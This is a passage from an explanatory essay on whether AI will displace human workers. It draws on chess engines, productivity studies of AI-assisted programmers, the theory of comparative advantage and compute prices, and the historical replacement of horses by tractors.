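where d is the engine's rating minus its opponent's, and a draw counts as half a point. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, which corresponds to a gap of about 60 points. In 2006 the engine Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2, which corresponds to about 120. Six games are too few for an accurate figure, but nobody doubts the direction. The best engines now have ratings of around 3,650, some 800 points above the best players, who could expect about one point from a hundred games.

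For some years after Deep Blue's victory, people could still beat chess engines by using engines too. In *freestyle* chess, players may consult any program during a game. Two amateurs with ordinary computers won a large freestyle tournament in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. According to *Modeling the Centaur*, human-machine teams in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008 outperformed both the best humans and the best machines alone.

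The people on these teams mostly decided which program to trust when several disagreed, rather than correcting the engine's chess, as the economist Tyler Cowen explains in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). They could also rule out some moves in advance so that the computer didn't waste time on them.

The teams' lead was less clear than this suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a 2013 engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by engines alone. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked the performances by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choices, but they did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked them by the size of their mistakes.

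It is also unclear when the lead ended. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reports Cowen's view that, as of 2008, a team was generally better than an engine alone, but that this was becoming less true. The big freestyle series stopped that year, so there are no comparable later results. By 2024, Cowen was writing that engines had for years been too strong for human involvement to make sense. Choosing between engines has since become useful again, because the leading ones work in different ways, but a program now does the choosing.

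Steady progress can make this kind of change look sudden. Suppose a chess engine starts 800 Elo points below the world champion and gains 50 points a year. Its expected score against the champion is 1% at first and still only 9% after eight years. It then rises to 24% after 12 years, 50% after 16, 76% after 20 and 91% after 24.

The change is even sharper if we look only at who wins a match. If no game ends in a draw, the engine's chance of winning a 25-game match is about 7% when it is 100 points behind and 93% when it is 100 points ahead. An engine that gains 50 points a year on its opponent makes that shift in four years. A human-machine team that starts 100 points ahead of an engine playing alone would fall 100 points behind in the same time if the engine gained on it at that rate.

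### When does a person improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

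| People with AI, compared with | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creative tasks | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, could be due to chance, since only 34 of the results came from such tasks. The last two rows matter more, and both come from one experiment. People sorted pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI again got 73% right, people got only 55%, and together they got 69%, which is worse than the AI alone.

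In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. If they are right, more work will resemble the hotel reviews as AI improves. A different division of labour might avoid the problem, but only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

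Most of these experiments used older and narrower systems than today's language models, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Newer office-task comparisons by Zeinali and colleagues are more favourable to people. If the AI judge was right, they imply that experts who used AI did better than the best model alone at least about half the time.

### Do programmers get more done with AI?

Researchers have studied software developers more closely than any other workers who use AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (likely range 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

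A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. The trial therefore missed tasks where AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger.

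Working faster doesn't necessarily mean producing more value. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. For example, researchers might have AI build an interactive display of their data that they would never have bothered to make by hand. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

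Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out the gain from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In the simplest of his models, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, output rises 2.8 times. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5, because AI may write wordier or less useful code, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

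Researchers also disagree about what to measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of developers' productivity in the studies they reviewed, and a typical study used five. They conclude that AI can help, but that no simple figure holds in every setting.

### From code to finished software

People who want an app don't benefit from code that never becomes one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through successive generations of AI tools. With all the tools combined, developers saved 180% more sets of code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores gained many new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

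To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They put it at 0.25, which is very low. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, is

Y = [½C^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where Y is finished software, C is code and H is the human effort that goes into testing, reviewing and releasing it. All three start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, finished software increases by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would increase it by only 26%.

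Anthropic's figures don't fit such a low elasticity. Kwa infers that the elasticity at Anthropic must be at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean staff were writing code more than 23 times as fast as before, which he finds implausible. But he looks at how researchers divide their own time, whereas Demirer and colleagues look at how code passes through several stages to a release. Some of the gap in their data may also reflect a delay, since code can take weeks or months to ship (Quartz, 2026). The amount of code is certainly growing fast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.46 million public sets of code changes credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but cautions that this doesn't show how much more usable software people got.

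### Why checking becomes the limit

Suppose a change to a program takes three hours to write and one hour to check. A developer who does both completes 10 changes in a 40-hour week. If AI writes the code instantly, she can spend the whole week checking and complete 40. Her checking time then limits her output, so to complete more, she has to check less carefully or let a machine do the checking.

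*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before they go into the product. By April 2026 the average developer was producing 44 a month, up from 21. The researchers attribute a rise of about 46% to AI in their main estimate, though the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. They consider this close to the best case, since the firm put no limit on spending on AI tools.

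The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI reviewed 84%, up from 19%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality did not drop suddenly, but some faults take much longer to appear.

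Other organisations show a similar pattern. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), regular contributors to open-source AI projects at 224 organisations submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024, while reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by about half.

Better AI doesn't always make checking easier. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* that using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all the failures in which a program crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran normally and gave a wrong number. Most of the remaining errors would therefore go unnoticed unless someone checked for them.

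A firm can avoid the limit by having AI check AI's work, as this firm largely did. Its people then release more software but understand less of it, which also weakens their oversight.

### What people can add for longest

Choosing between engines was a valuable human skill in chess only while people did it better than a program. The human contributions most likely to last are those that don't depend on being better than a machine.

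The clearest example is saying what one wants. An AI system may predict which kitchen a family will like, but the family decides whether the prediction was right. This gives people a say for as long as the work is for them, but it doesn't give them much employment, because a family can choose a kitchen in an afternoon, while fitting it takes weeks.

Local knowledge provides more work, but this advantage is easier to lose. An employee may know things nobody has written down, such as why an old program treats one customer differently or which manager will object to a change. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that AI can clear a bottleneck as long as the bottleneck doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI increased output by 44% in newer projects but by only 12% in those begun before 2022, and the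 smaller gain could be due to chance. Older projects tend to contain more unwritten history, though they also used older technology. The advantage of local knowledge shrinks whenever a company records what its staff know or lets an AI agent read their messages.

People may still be needed for accountability after they lose any advantage in skill, because nobody can send an AI system to prison or take away its medical licence. The law may require a doctor to approve a treatment even if an AI system chooses treatments better than she does. But her approval protects the patient only if she has time to understand what she is approving. If she has to approve hundreds of treatments a day, she may approve them without question, like the reviewers who accepted code without comment.

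### Could people upgrade themselves?

Some people hope to keep up with AI by connecting their brains directly to computers. In 2023, a team at Stanford University reported that an implant had turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. People in ordinary conversation speak at about 150 words a minute. Such implants can greatly help people who have lost their speech, but they don't yet let anyone communicate faster than a healthy person can talk.

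A much faster link would not make people think any faster. The code reviewers were short of time to understand the changes, and sending their comments faster would have saved them very little time. Stimulant drugs have at most small effects on how well healthy people think. Choosing embryos for genes linked to intelligence would be slow to have any effect, since a child born today won't start work for about 20 years.

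## Does comparative advantage guarantee people a living?

Suppose AI becomes better than people at every job, even if people enhance themselves. Economists still have a reason to expect people to work. A lawyer who is faster than her clerk at everything gains by leaving the letters to him and spending her time on legal work, and the owner of an AI system could gain in the same way by leaving some jobs to people. This principle of comparative advantage is sound, but it only determines who should do which job, and that job may not pay enough to live on.

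### A cook, a computer and the price of a meal

The economist David Ricardo set out the principle in 1817 with an example in which Portugal could make both cloth and wine with less labour than England, but had a greater advantage in wine. Portugal could therefore get more cloth by making wine and trading it than by weaving the cloth itself.

People and AI could trade in the same way. People's output is limited by their time, and AI's by *compute*, the computing capacity it runs on. Suppose that in an hour a person can cook one meal, from ingredients the customer supplies, or write one report. An hour of compute, with robots to do the cooking, produces 20 meals or 100 reports. AI has the absolute advantage in both, but each meal it cooks takes the place of five reports it could have written, while each meal the person cooks takes the place of only one. The person therefore has the comparative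 advantage in meals.

If she cooks a meal and exchanges it for three reports, she is two reports better off than if she had spent the hour writing. The AI system's owner would have given up five reports to have it cook that meal, so he is also two reports better off. Any price between one and five reports benefits them both.

The gain from dividing work by comparative advantage can be large. Suppose a town has 100 hours of human work and 10 hours of compute, and wants 100 meals. If people cook, the AI system can write 1,000 reports. If the AI system cooks, it spends half its time on the meals and writes only 500 reports. People write another 100, so the town gets 600.

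Trade pays in this example whether compute is cheap or expensive, but the wage depends on the price of compute. If compute costs $10 an hour, AI can cook a meal for $0.50 and write a report for $0.10. Nobody will pay a person more than $0.50 to cook a meal, and she won't accept less than $0.10, because she could earn that by writing reports. Her hourly wage must therefore lie between $0.10 and $0.50. If compute costs $1,000 an hour, the same reasoning gives a wage between $10 and $50, although she cooks no faster than before. In general, if compute costs p dollars an hour, her wage w satisfies

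p/100 ≤ w ≤ p/20

The wage is at the top of this range when people can't cook all the meals that customers want. The AI system then has to cook the rest, so a meal sells for what it costs the system to make one. The wage is at the bottom when there are so many people that some of them have to write reports.

If she needs $6 a day to live on and works ten hours a day, she has to earn $0.60 an hour. She can't earn that if compute costs less than $12 an hour, and she always can if it costs more than $60.

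| Price of an hour of compute | Hourly wage | Pay for a ten-hour day | Does it cover $6 a day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.10 to $0.50 | $1 to $5 | No |
| $30 | $0.30 to $1.50 | $3 to $15 | Only if the wage is high enough in the range |
| $100 | $1 to $5 | $10 to $50 | Yes |
| $1,000 | $10 to $50 | $100 to $500 | Yes |

A cook who earns $0.50 an hour could go hungry even though that wage pays for someone to prepare a meal, because it leaves nothing for the ingredients. Ingredients and housing require land and energy, which may not get cheaper when compute does.

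### Could scarce compute keep wages high?

The best-known case that people could still earn a good living is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every conceivable task, but he still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs. Many readers took this as a promise. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he explained that he had meant it only as a possibility, and only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.

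He thinks compute could be that limit. In his example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in an hour's appointment, or $2,000 doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same appointment. If her next best use of the hour is worth $50, she and the AI system together produce $1,050 when the system sees the patient, and $2,200 when she sees the patient and the system does the engineering. So she keeps her job even though the system is five times better at it.

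The same can happen within one job. Econlib gives the example of a radiologist, who reads scans but also explains results to patients and consults other doctors. The compute needed to replace her in those conversations could be used to read thousands of scans instead, so it may make sense to leave the conversations to her.

The doctor in Smith's example still sees the patient only because there isn't enough compute for the AI system to do both jobs. If a chip maker could supply another unit of compute for $300, someone would buy it and have the AI system see the patient too. Smith's argument holds only if compute stays expensive even after companies have built as much as they find profitable.

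The reason compute is scarce also matters. Smith points out that people need energy to live but not compute. If companies could make more compute just by using more energy, they might outbid people for fuel and electricity, and even for the energy used to grow food. He compares this with the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. Engines displaced horses partly through a similar contest, for city land and the time people spent caring for the animals.

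Smith argues that energy is not the main limit, citing Rock's law, the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the long run, so something else must be making the factories more expensive. But compute doesn't necessarily become more expensive when factories do, because newer factories make far more powerful chips. *We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates that the total capacity of the world's computers has grown a millionfold, from about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 to about 10²¹ now.

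The same estimates suggest that compute is still scarce compared with human brains. If one brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, the world's 10²¹ operations a second equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The world's compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains. This is a rough guide, because an AI system may need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job. The comparison suggests that Smith's limit could hold for some time, but it doesn't show that the limit will last.

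Some readers objected that compute would eventually become too cheap for any of this to matter. Smith replied that no amount of compute would be enough, because a richer society would demand more from AI, which would raise the value of its best uses. But the total value of compute can rise while the value of each unit falls. Suppose the world has 1,000 units worth $2,000 an hour each, and later a million units worth $20 an hour each. The total rises from $2 million an hour to $20 million, but the most a person can earn for an hour of work that saves a tenth of a unit falls from $200 to $2.

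Smith would be right if demand grew fast enough to hold up the price of each unit of compute, but abundance alone doesn't ensure that. In Restrepo's basic model, when compute is the limiting factor, the value of each unit falls as compute accumulates, then settles at a positive level. Total wages still rise as it falls, because more compute makes the work left to people more valuable.

A government could also keep compute scarce by law. In the repost, Smith favours some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land people need. Such a limit would make his condition more likely to hold, but people's wages would then depend on the government keeping it.

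### The missing wage floor

Many people who accept Ricardo's theorem reply that it puts no lower limit on wages. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), for example, Matthew Barnett argues that comparative advantage is compatible with wages so low that people can't afford enough food. He thinks what jobs will pay matters more than whether they exist, because anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage.

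*Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) adds that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains. People could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks and earn a fraction of what they earn now. The principle already applies to everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people don't get enough to eat.

Where only people can do the work, wages can't stay below subsistence forever, because workers would starve, labour would become scarce and wages would rise again. According to Epoch AI, AI that could replace people in every job would remove this floor. Suppose a person needs $6 a day to live, and a machine that does the same work costs $2 a day to build and run. If companies can keep adding machines at that price, competition pushes the wage towards $2. The wage doesn't recover when there are fewer human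 workers, because machines take their place.

A minimum wage would not solve the problem. If employers must pay the cook at least $7 an hour, nobody will hire her unless compute costs at least $140 an hour (20 times $7). If compute is cheaper than that, she loses the badly paid job she could have had without the minimum wage.

A person's comparative advantage can also move from one job to another. Suppose better robots let an hour of compute produce 200 meals instead of 20, while it still produces 100 reports. A machine-cooked meal now uses the compute needed for half a report, so the person's comparative advantage moves to reports. If compute still costs $10 an hour, the most she can earn falls from $0.50 to $0.10, and she has to change jobs to earn even that. Smith also worries about such shifts. He imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years and then leaving it to people again because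 compute has become more valuable elsewhere. By then, many medical schools would have closed.

Finally, the example treats every meal as equally good. That is reasonable for many goods, but a patient who needs one correct diagnosis can't replace it with five mediocre ones. If an AI system's diagnosis is much safer, the patient might refuse a human doctor's even if it were free. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects more generally that the principle relies on simplifying assumptions that fail far from the situations economists designed it for. This is a good objection to applying the principle to every kind of work, though a slower or slightly worse result may still be acceptable for plenty of work.

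### When AI can do both jobs

The theorem of comparative advantage doesn't imply that AI would leave whole occupations to people. Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods, it predicts only that at least one country will specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods itself, and its own costs then set the prices at which the two countries trade.

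Suppose the town wants ten reports with every meal. With 100 hours of human work and 10 hours of compute, people cook all the meals, 100 in total, and the AI system writes all the reports, 1,000 in total. Now suppose the town has 1,000 hours of compute. If the AI system wrote only reports, the town would have 100,000 reports but still only 100 meals. The town does better to use 330 hours of compute for cooking, which gives it 6,700 meals and 67,000 reports. People still cook 100 meals, but that is now only 1.5% of the meals. If they all stopped working, the AI system could still produce 6,667 meals and 66,667 reports, a loss of 0.5%.

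Restrepo's model applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. He calls work *bottleneck* work if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its price rises without limit. Producing energy and delivering goods are among his possible examples. If people were the only ones doing such work, it would hold everything else back, so AI eventually does it as well. People can go on doing it alongside AI, and for those who do, the long-run wage is

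W = A × CEU

where A is the price of compute and CEU, short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace an hour of the person's most compute-intensive work. For the cook, that is a twentieth of an hour, or three minutes. She earns the price of three minutes of compute, which is the top of the range in the first example. A very large partner therefore gives her the best wage that the range allows, but if compute costs $10 an hour, that is still only $0.50.

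Some less essential work may also remain entirely human. Restrepo suggests the arts and hospitality as possibilities. But in his model, such work pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace the people doing it, because otherwise somebody would automate it.

Restrepo also gives a reason to expect that workers as a group won't become poorer. They could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so an economy that uses its resources efficiently has to pay them at least as much in total as they earned before AGI. In the example, people could leave the town and cook for one another. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if production needs scarce resources other than compute and human skill. People in the zone would then have to compete with the AI economy for those resources, which for the cooks would include kitchen space and ingredients.

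He expects the damage from this to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that even if it didn't, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would help people who own land, but people with only their work to sell could still lose.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Any trade takes time and other resources, for example to find a partner, explain what one wants and check the result. The simple form of the theorem leaves these out. If they are worth more than the gain from trading, the two sides do better without each other.

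People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Katja Grace (2023) points out that ants could do a lot of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or finding leaks inside walls. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and that they might work for $5. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks such a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria every day. Light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour in the United States.

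Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can explain a job to an ant or promise it sugar, and an ant may not be able to keep a promise. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so she thinks the comparison with ants fails on this point.

She also thinks that trading with even an unskilled creature can be worthwhile, if only to get it out of the way. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would benefit. Likewise, an AI system that wanted a piece of land might spend less by paying the people there to move than by fighting them.

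But even if people and AI can communicate, trade between them may not be profitable. An hour of the cook's work saves three minutes of compute. If an AI system needs four minutes of compute to instruct her and check her cooking, it does better to cook the meal itself. The compute needed for supervision may fall as AI improves, but so may the compute that her work saves. Grace accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people if people could communicate with them. Ants can do things that people can't, while AI may one day do everything that people do. Grace doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people could remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

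### When the stronger side could simply take

Ricardo's theorem shows that two sides can each do at least as well by trading as they would alone. It assumes that each can refuse to trade and keep what it has, so it does not show that either would gain more from trading than from robbing the other. European settlers in North America bought furs from Native American peoples for centuries, and over the same period they and their governments took most of those peoples' land.

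Grace argues that a stronger party can't take most of what ants have to offer, because the ants' value lies in what they can do. This is less reassuring for people, because slave owners took human labour by force for thousands of years, helped by their victims' ability to understand orders. Being able to communicate makes people better trading partners than ants, but also easier to threaten.

People also have things that a stronger party could use without them. Suppose the cook's work is worth $5 a day, and she owns land that a data centre would rent for $100 a day. She can live well on the rent without working, as long as the data centre's owners respect her property. But if they chose to take the land, she couldn't stop them by threatening to stop cooking. At the top of the wage range, they would lose nothing if she stopped, because her wage already equals the cost of having a machine do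 the work.

The police, a court, or an AI system with no wish to harm her might still protect her. Smith assumes that people own the AI systems and receive the profits, but he also worries that AI might one day demand to own itself. Whether people could then keep their property depends on who makes and enforces the law, which comparative advantage does not determine.

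## Why did engines replace horses, and are people different?

Horses kept a comparative advantage in some jobs for decades after engines arrived, but the number of horses and mules on American farms still fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses often come up in writing about AI because they are the clearest case of workers whose labour stopped paying for their upkeep.

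### Why railways created work for horses

At first, steam engines made horses more useful. In early 1830, twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened that year, and by 1833 only one coach was left. But trains ran only between stations, so extra passengers and freight created more work for horse-drawn cabs and carts at each end. The number of horses working in English transport roughly quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

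In the United States, most of the growth was on farms. The agricultural census counted 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 25.2 million in 1920, according to USDA's *Horses and Mules*. In the seven states from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Kansas and Missouri, the number rose from 0.2 million to 7.8 million as settlers turned prairie into fields and railways carried their grain to distant buyers. Because locomotives could do only one of the horse's jobs, they made its other work more valuable.

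### How the remaining jobs disappeared

The internal combustion engine took over the remaining work in stages, starting in the cities. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the American tractor, puts the number of horses off farms at 3.45 million in 1910, 2.13 million in 1920 and 380,000 in 1925. The last figure may be too low, since Time magazine still allowed for 1.8 million city horses in the mid-1920s. But the land used to feed animals off farms also shrank, from 14 million acres in 1915 to 2 million in 1930.

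Farm work took longer to mechanise. The first petrol tractors were huge and could plough and harrow but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed a horse for anything. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) found that about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days a year.

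| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million | No figure |
| 1910 | 24.0 million | No figure |
| 1920 | 25.2 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 million | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 million | 97% (1960) |

The animal counts come from the census and include colts. Olmstead and Rhode estimated the power shares. In their annual series, the number of animals peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The number old enough to work peaked at 20.7 million in 1923. By 1954, farms had more tractors (4.7 million) than horses and mules (4.1 million), according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

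### What it cost to keep a horse

A farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, whether or not it worked. Between 1880 and 1920, farm draft animals consumed the output of roughly 22% of all harvested cropland. Farmers also spent 792 million hours looking after them in 1944, or about 63 hours for each of the 12.6 million animals. A tractor burned fuel only while it was running. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which tractors cut the operating cost per acre of certain jobs by up to half compared with mules.

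Most studies of the period found little difference in cost between tractors and horses. Olmstead and Rhode explain that this was because tractors made horses cheaper. As demand for horses fell, so did their price, and by 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half what it had been in 1915, after inflation. Land that had grown feed could now grow food, which pushed down crop prices and made the remaining horses cheaper to feed.

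Horses could keep working for years after it stopped making sense to breed them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tractor can do one horse's work for $100 a year, and the horse's feed, stable and care cost $80. A farmer who already has a horse saves $20 a year by keeping it. But if raising a new horse adds $30 for each year it will work, the total is $110, and nobody has a reason to breed one. The old horses work until they die, and none replace them. If better tractors then cut the $100 to $70, a farmer saves money by replacing even a horse he already has.

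Breeders responded much as this example suggests. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of raising one reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7% to 9%. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and male donkeys typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade to the mid-1920s. Breeders judged the market better than the Department of Agriculture, which expected a shortage and, according to Time, advised farmers to breed more mares.

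### From Leontief to Jones

The economist Wassily Leontief made the horse a standard comparison in debates about automation. By 1966 he was using the decline of horses to illustrate what new technology could do to workers. Leontief (1979) also used the comparison to criticise the usual measure of labour productivity, which divides output by the number of workers. If a harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls from ten to two, output per horse rises fivefold, even though no horse works any better and eight are no longer used.

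In 1982, Leontief wrote that machines had begun to replace the human nervous system as well as human muscle (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2016). In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, as horses had lost theirs to tractors. A longer version, reposted by Fabius Maximus (2015), adds that a machine could in principle replace anyone who works by following specific instructions. Leontief also argued that people who lose their jobs might not be able to find others, because horses had not found new work.

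Leontief's timing was poor, since American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 but then stayed well below that level for most of the next four decades. Other economists still took up his comparison. In his 2007 book *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that Britain had more working horses in 1901 than ever before, long after the Industrial Revolution began. He wrote that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it eventually became too low to pay for their feed. In a 2015 Foreign Affairs essay, *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee thought Leontief might yet prove right about much human labour, but they stressed that people, unlike horses, want one another's company, can own capital and can vote.

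The most widely read recent version of the analogy is *Horses* (2025), a five-minute talk by Andy Jones, one of the first researchers at Anthropic. He argues that engines improved steadily for 200 years, by about 20% a decade, with no visible effect on horses, and that 90% of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He finds the same pattern in chess and in his own job. In 2024, he and other early employees were answering about 4,000 questions a month from new staff. That December, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, became good enough to answer some of them. Six months later, 80% of the questions he used to get had stopped, and Claude was answering about 30,000 a month at a thousandth of the cost.

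His figure for horses is wrong. Census counts fell by 60% between 1930 and 1950, from 18.9 million to 7.6 million, and by only 88% even from 1920 to 1959. The decline was roughly steady: farms lost 6.3 million animals in the 1920s, 5.0 million in the 1930s, 6.3 million in the 1940s and 4.7 million between 1950 and late 1959.

His claim that steady progress brings sudden replacement therefore fails for the number of horses, but it holds better for farmers' buying decisions. By the mid-1920s, horses still did most of the pulling but made up only 15% to 30% of new investment in farm power, except in the worst years of the Depression. The population fell slowly because a horse lives a long time and its owner has already paid for it. Replacing a horse saves only the cost of keeping it, whereas replacing a worker saves the whole wage, so jobs could disappear faster than horses did.

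The progress that mattered for horses was also not very steady. An engine that improves by 20% a decade is about 38 times as good after 200 years, but more power alone didn't enable engines to weed a cornfield. That took a new design, the general-purpose tractor, which went from nothing in 1924 to 85% of sales in 1940. Chess skill can be measured with a single rating, so steady progress leads fairly predictably to machines overtaking people. Most jobs are more like farm work than chess. Jones's own example covers one task, which he points out was only part of his job.

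### Would AI replace people as evenly as engines replaced horses?

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that people differ from horses in three ways. The first is that people and AI may not be *perfect substitutes*, meaning inputs that can replace each other at the same fixed ratio in every task. Tabarrok thinks engines and horses came close to this, because engines were about 100 times better at everything horses did. But AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers and of only two economists. People could then specialise where AI's lead is smallest, and each person would produce more as the number of AI systems grew.

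The history of the tractor doesn't support his description of horses. Olmstead and Rhode call tractors and horses "imperfect substitutes" in the tractor's first decades, because farmers still needed horses for many jobs. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules. If uneven ability had been enough to protect horses, it should have protected them then.

An uneven lead wasn't enough to protect horses because the owner of a machine cares about cost as well as speed. Suppose an hour with a tractor costs as much as four hours with a horse. If the tractor hauls 100 times as much as a horse but weeds only three times as fast, the horse is still the cheaper way to weed. If a new model weeds five times as fast, the tractor is cheaper at both jobs, even though its lead is still much larger in hauling. So an uneven lead protects the weaker party only while the machine's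 speed advantage in at least one job is smaller than its extra cost per hour, or while machines are too scarce to do everything (Noah Smith's condition for compute).

Horses also lost value in places that tractors had barely reached. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices had halved since 1920. Northern farms and cities no longer needed their animals, which drove down prices in the South. Caterpillar dealers in California took horses in part exchange and shipped them to southern buyers. Similarly, if AI did most office work but no plumbing, former office workers might train as plumbers and push down plumbers' pay.

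Tabarrok concedes that specialisation alone might not keep wages up, because AI could make what people produce so abundant that its price falls by more than their output rises. His argument therefore also depends on the other two differences.

### Technology that people can use

The second difference Tabarrok sees between people and horses is that new technology and capital make people more productive, while a horse can't drive a tractor. Farmers still earn a good living even though food has become much cheaper, because each farmer now produces far more of it.

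Horses did gain from technology for a long time. A horse could move about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, and horse-drawn mowers and planters made farm horses more valuable. Breeders also made horses bigger and stronger. These gains stopped mattering once it paid better to build equipment for tractors. By 1939, the tractor industry produced more value than the rest of the farm equipment industry, much of which was making implements for tractors to pull. A company might likewise stop buying better tools for its accountants if spending the same money on AI agents got more done.

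People's main advantage over horses is that they can change jobs. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving the labour of at least 1.7 million farm workers, which accounts for about 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Tractors therefore replaced people as well as horses, even though people could drive them. Many who left the land found work in factories, shops and offices, where tractors were no use, but horses had no comparable alternative.

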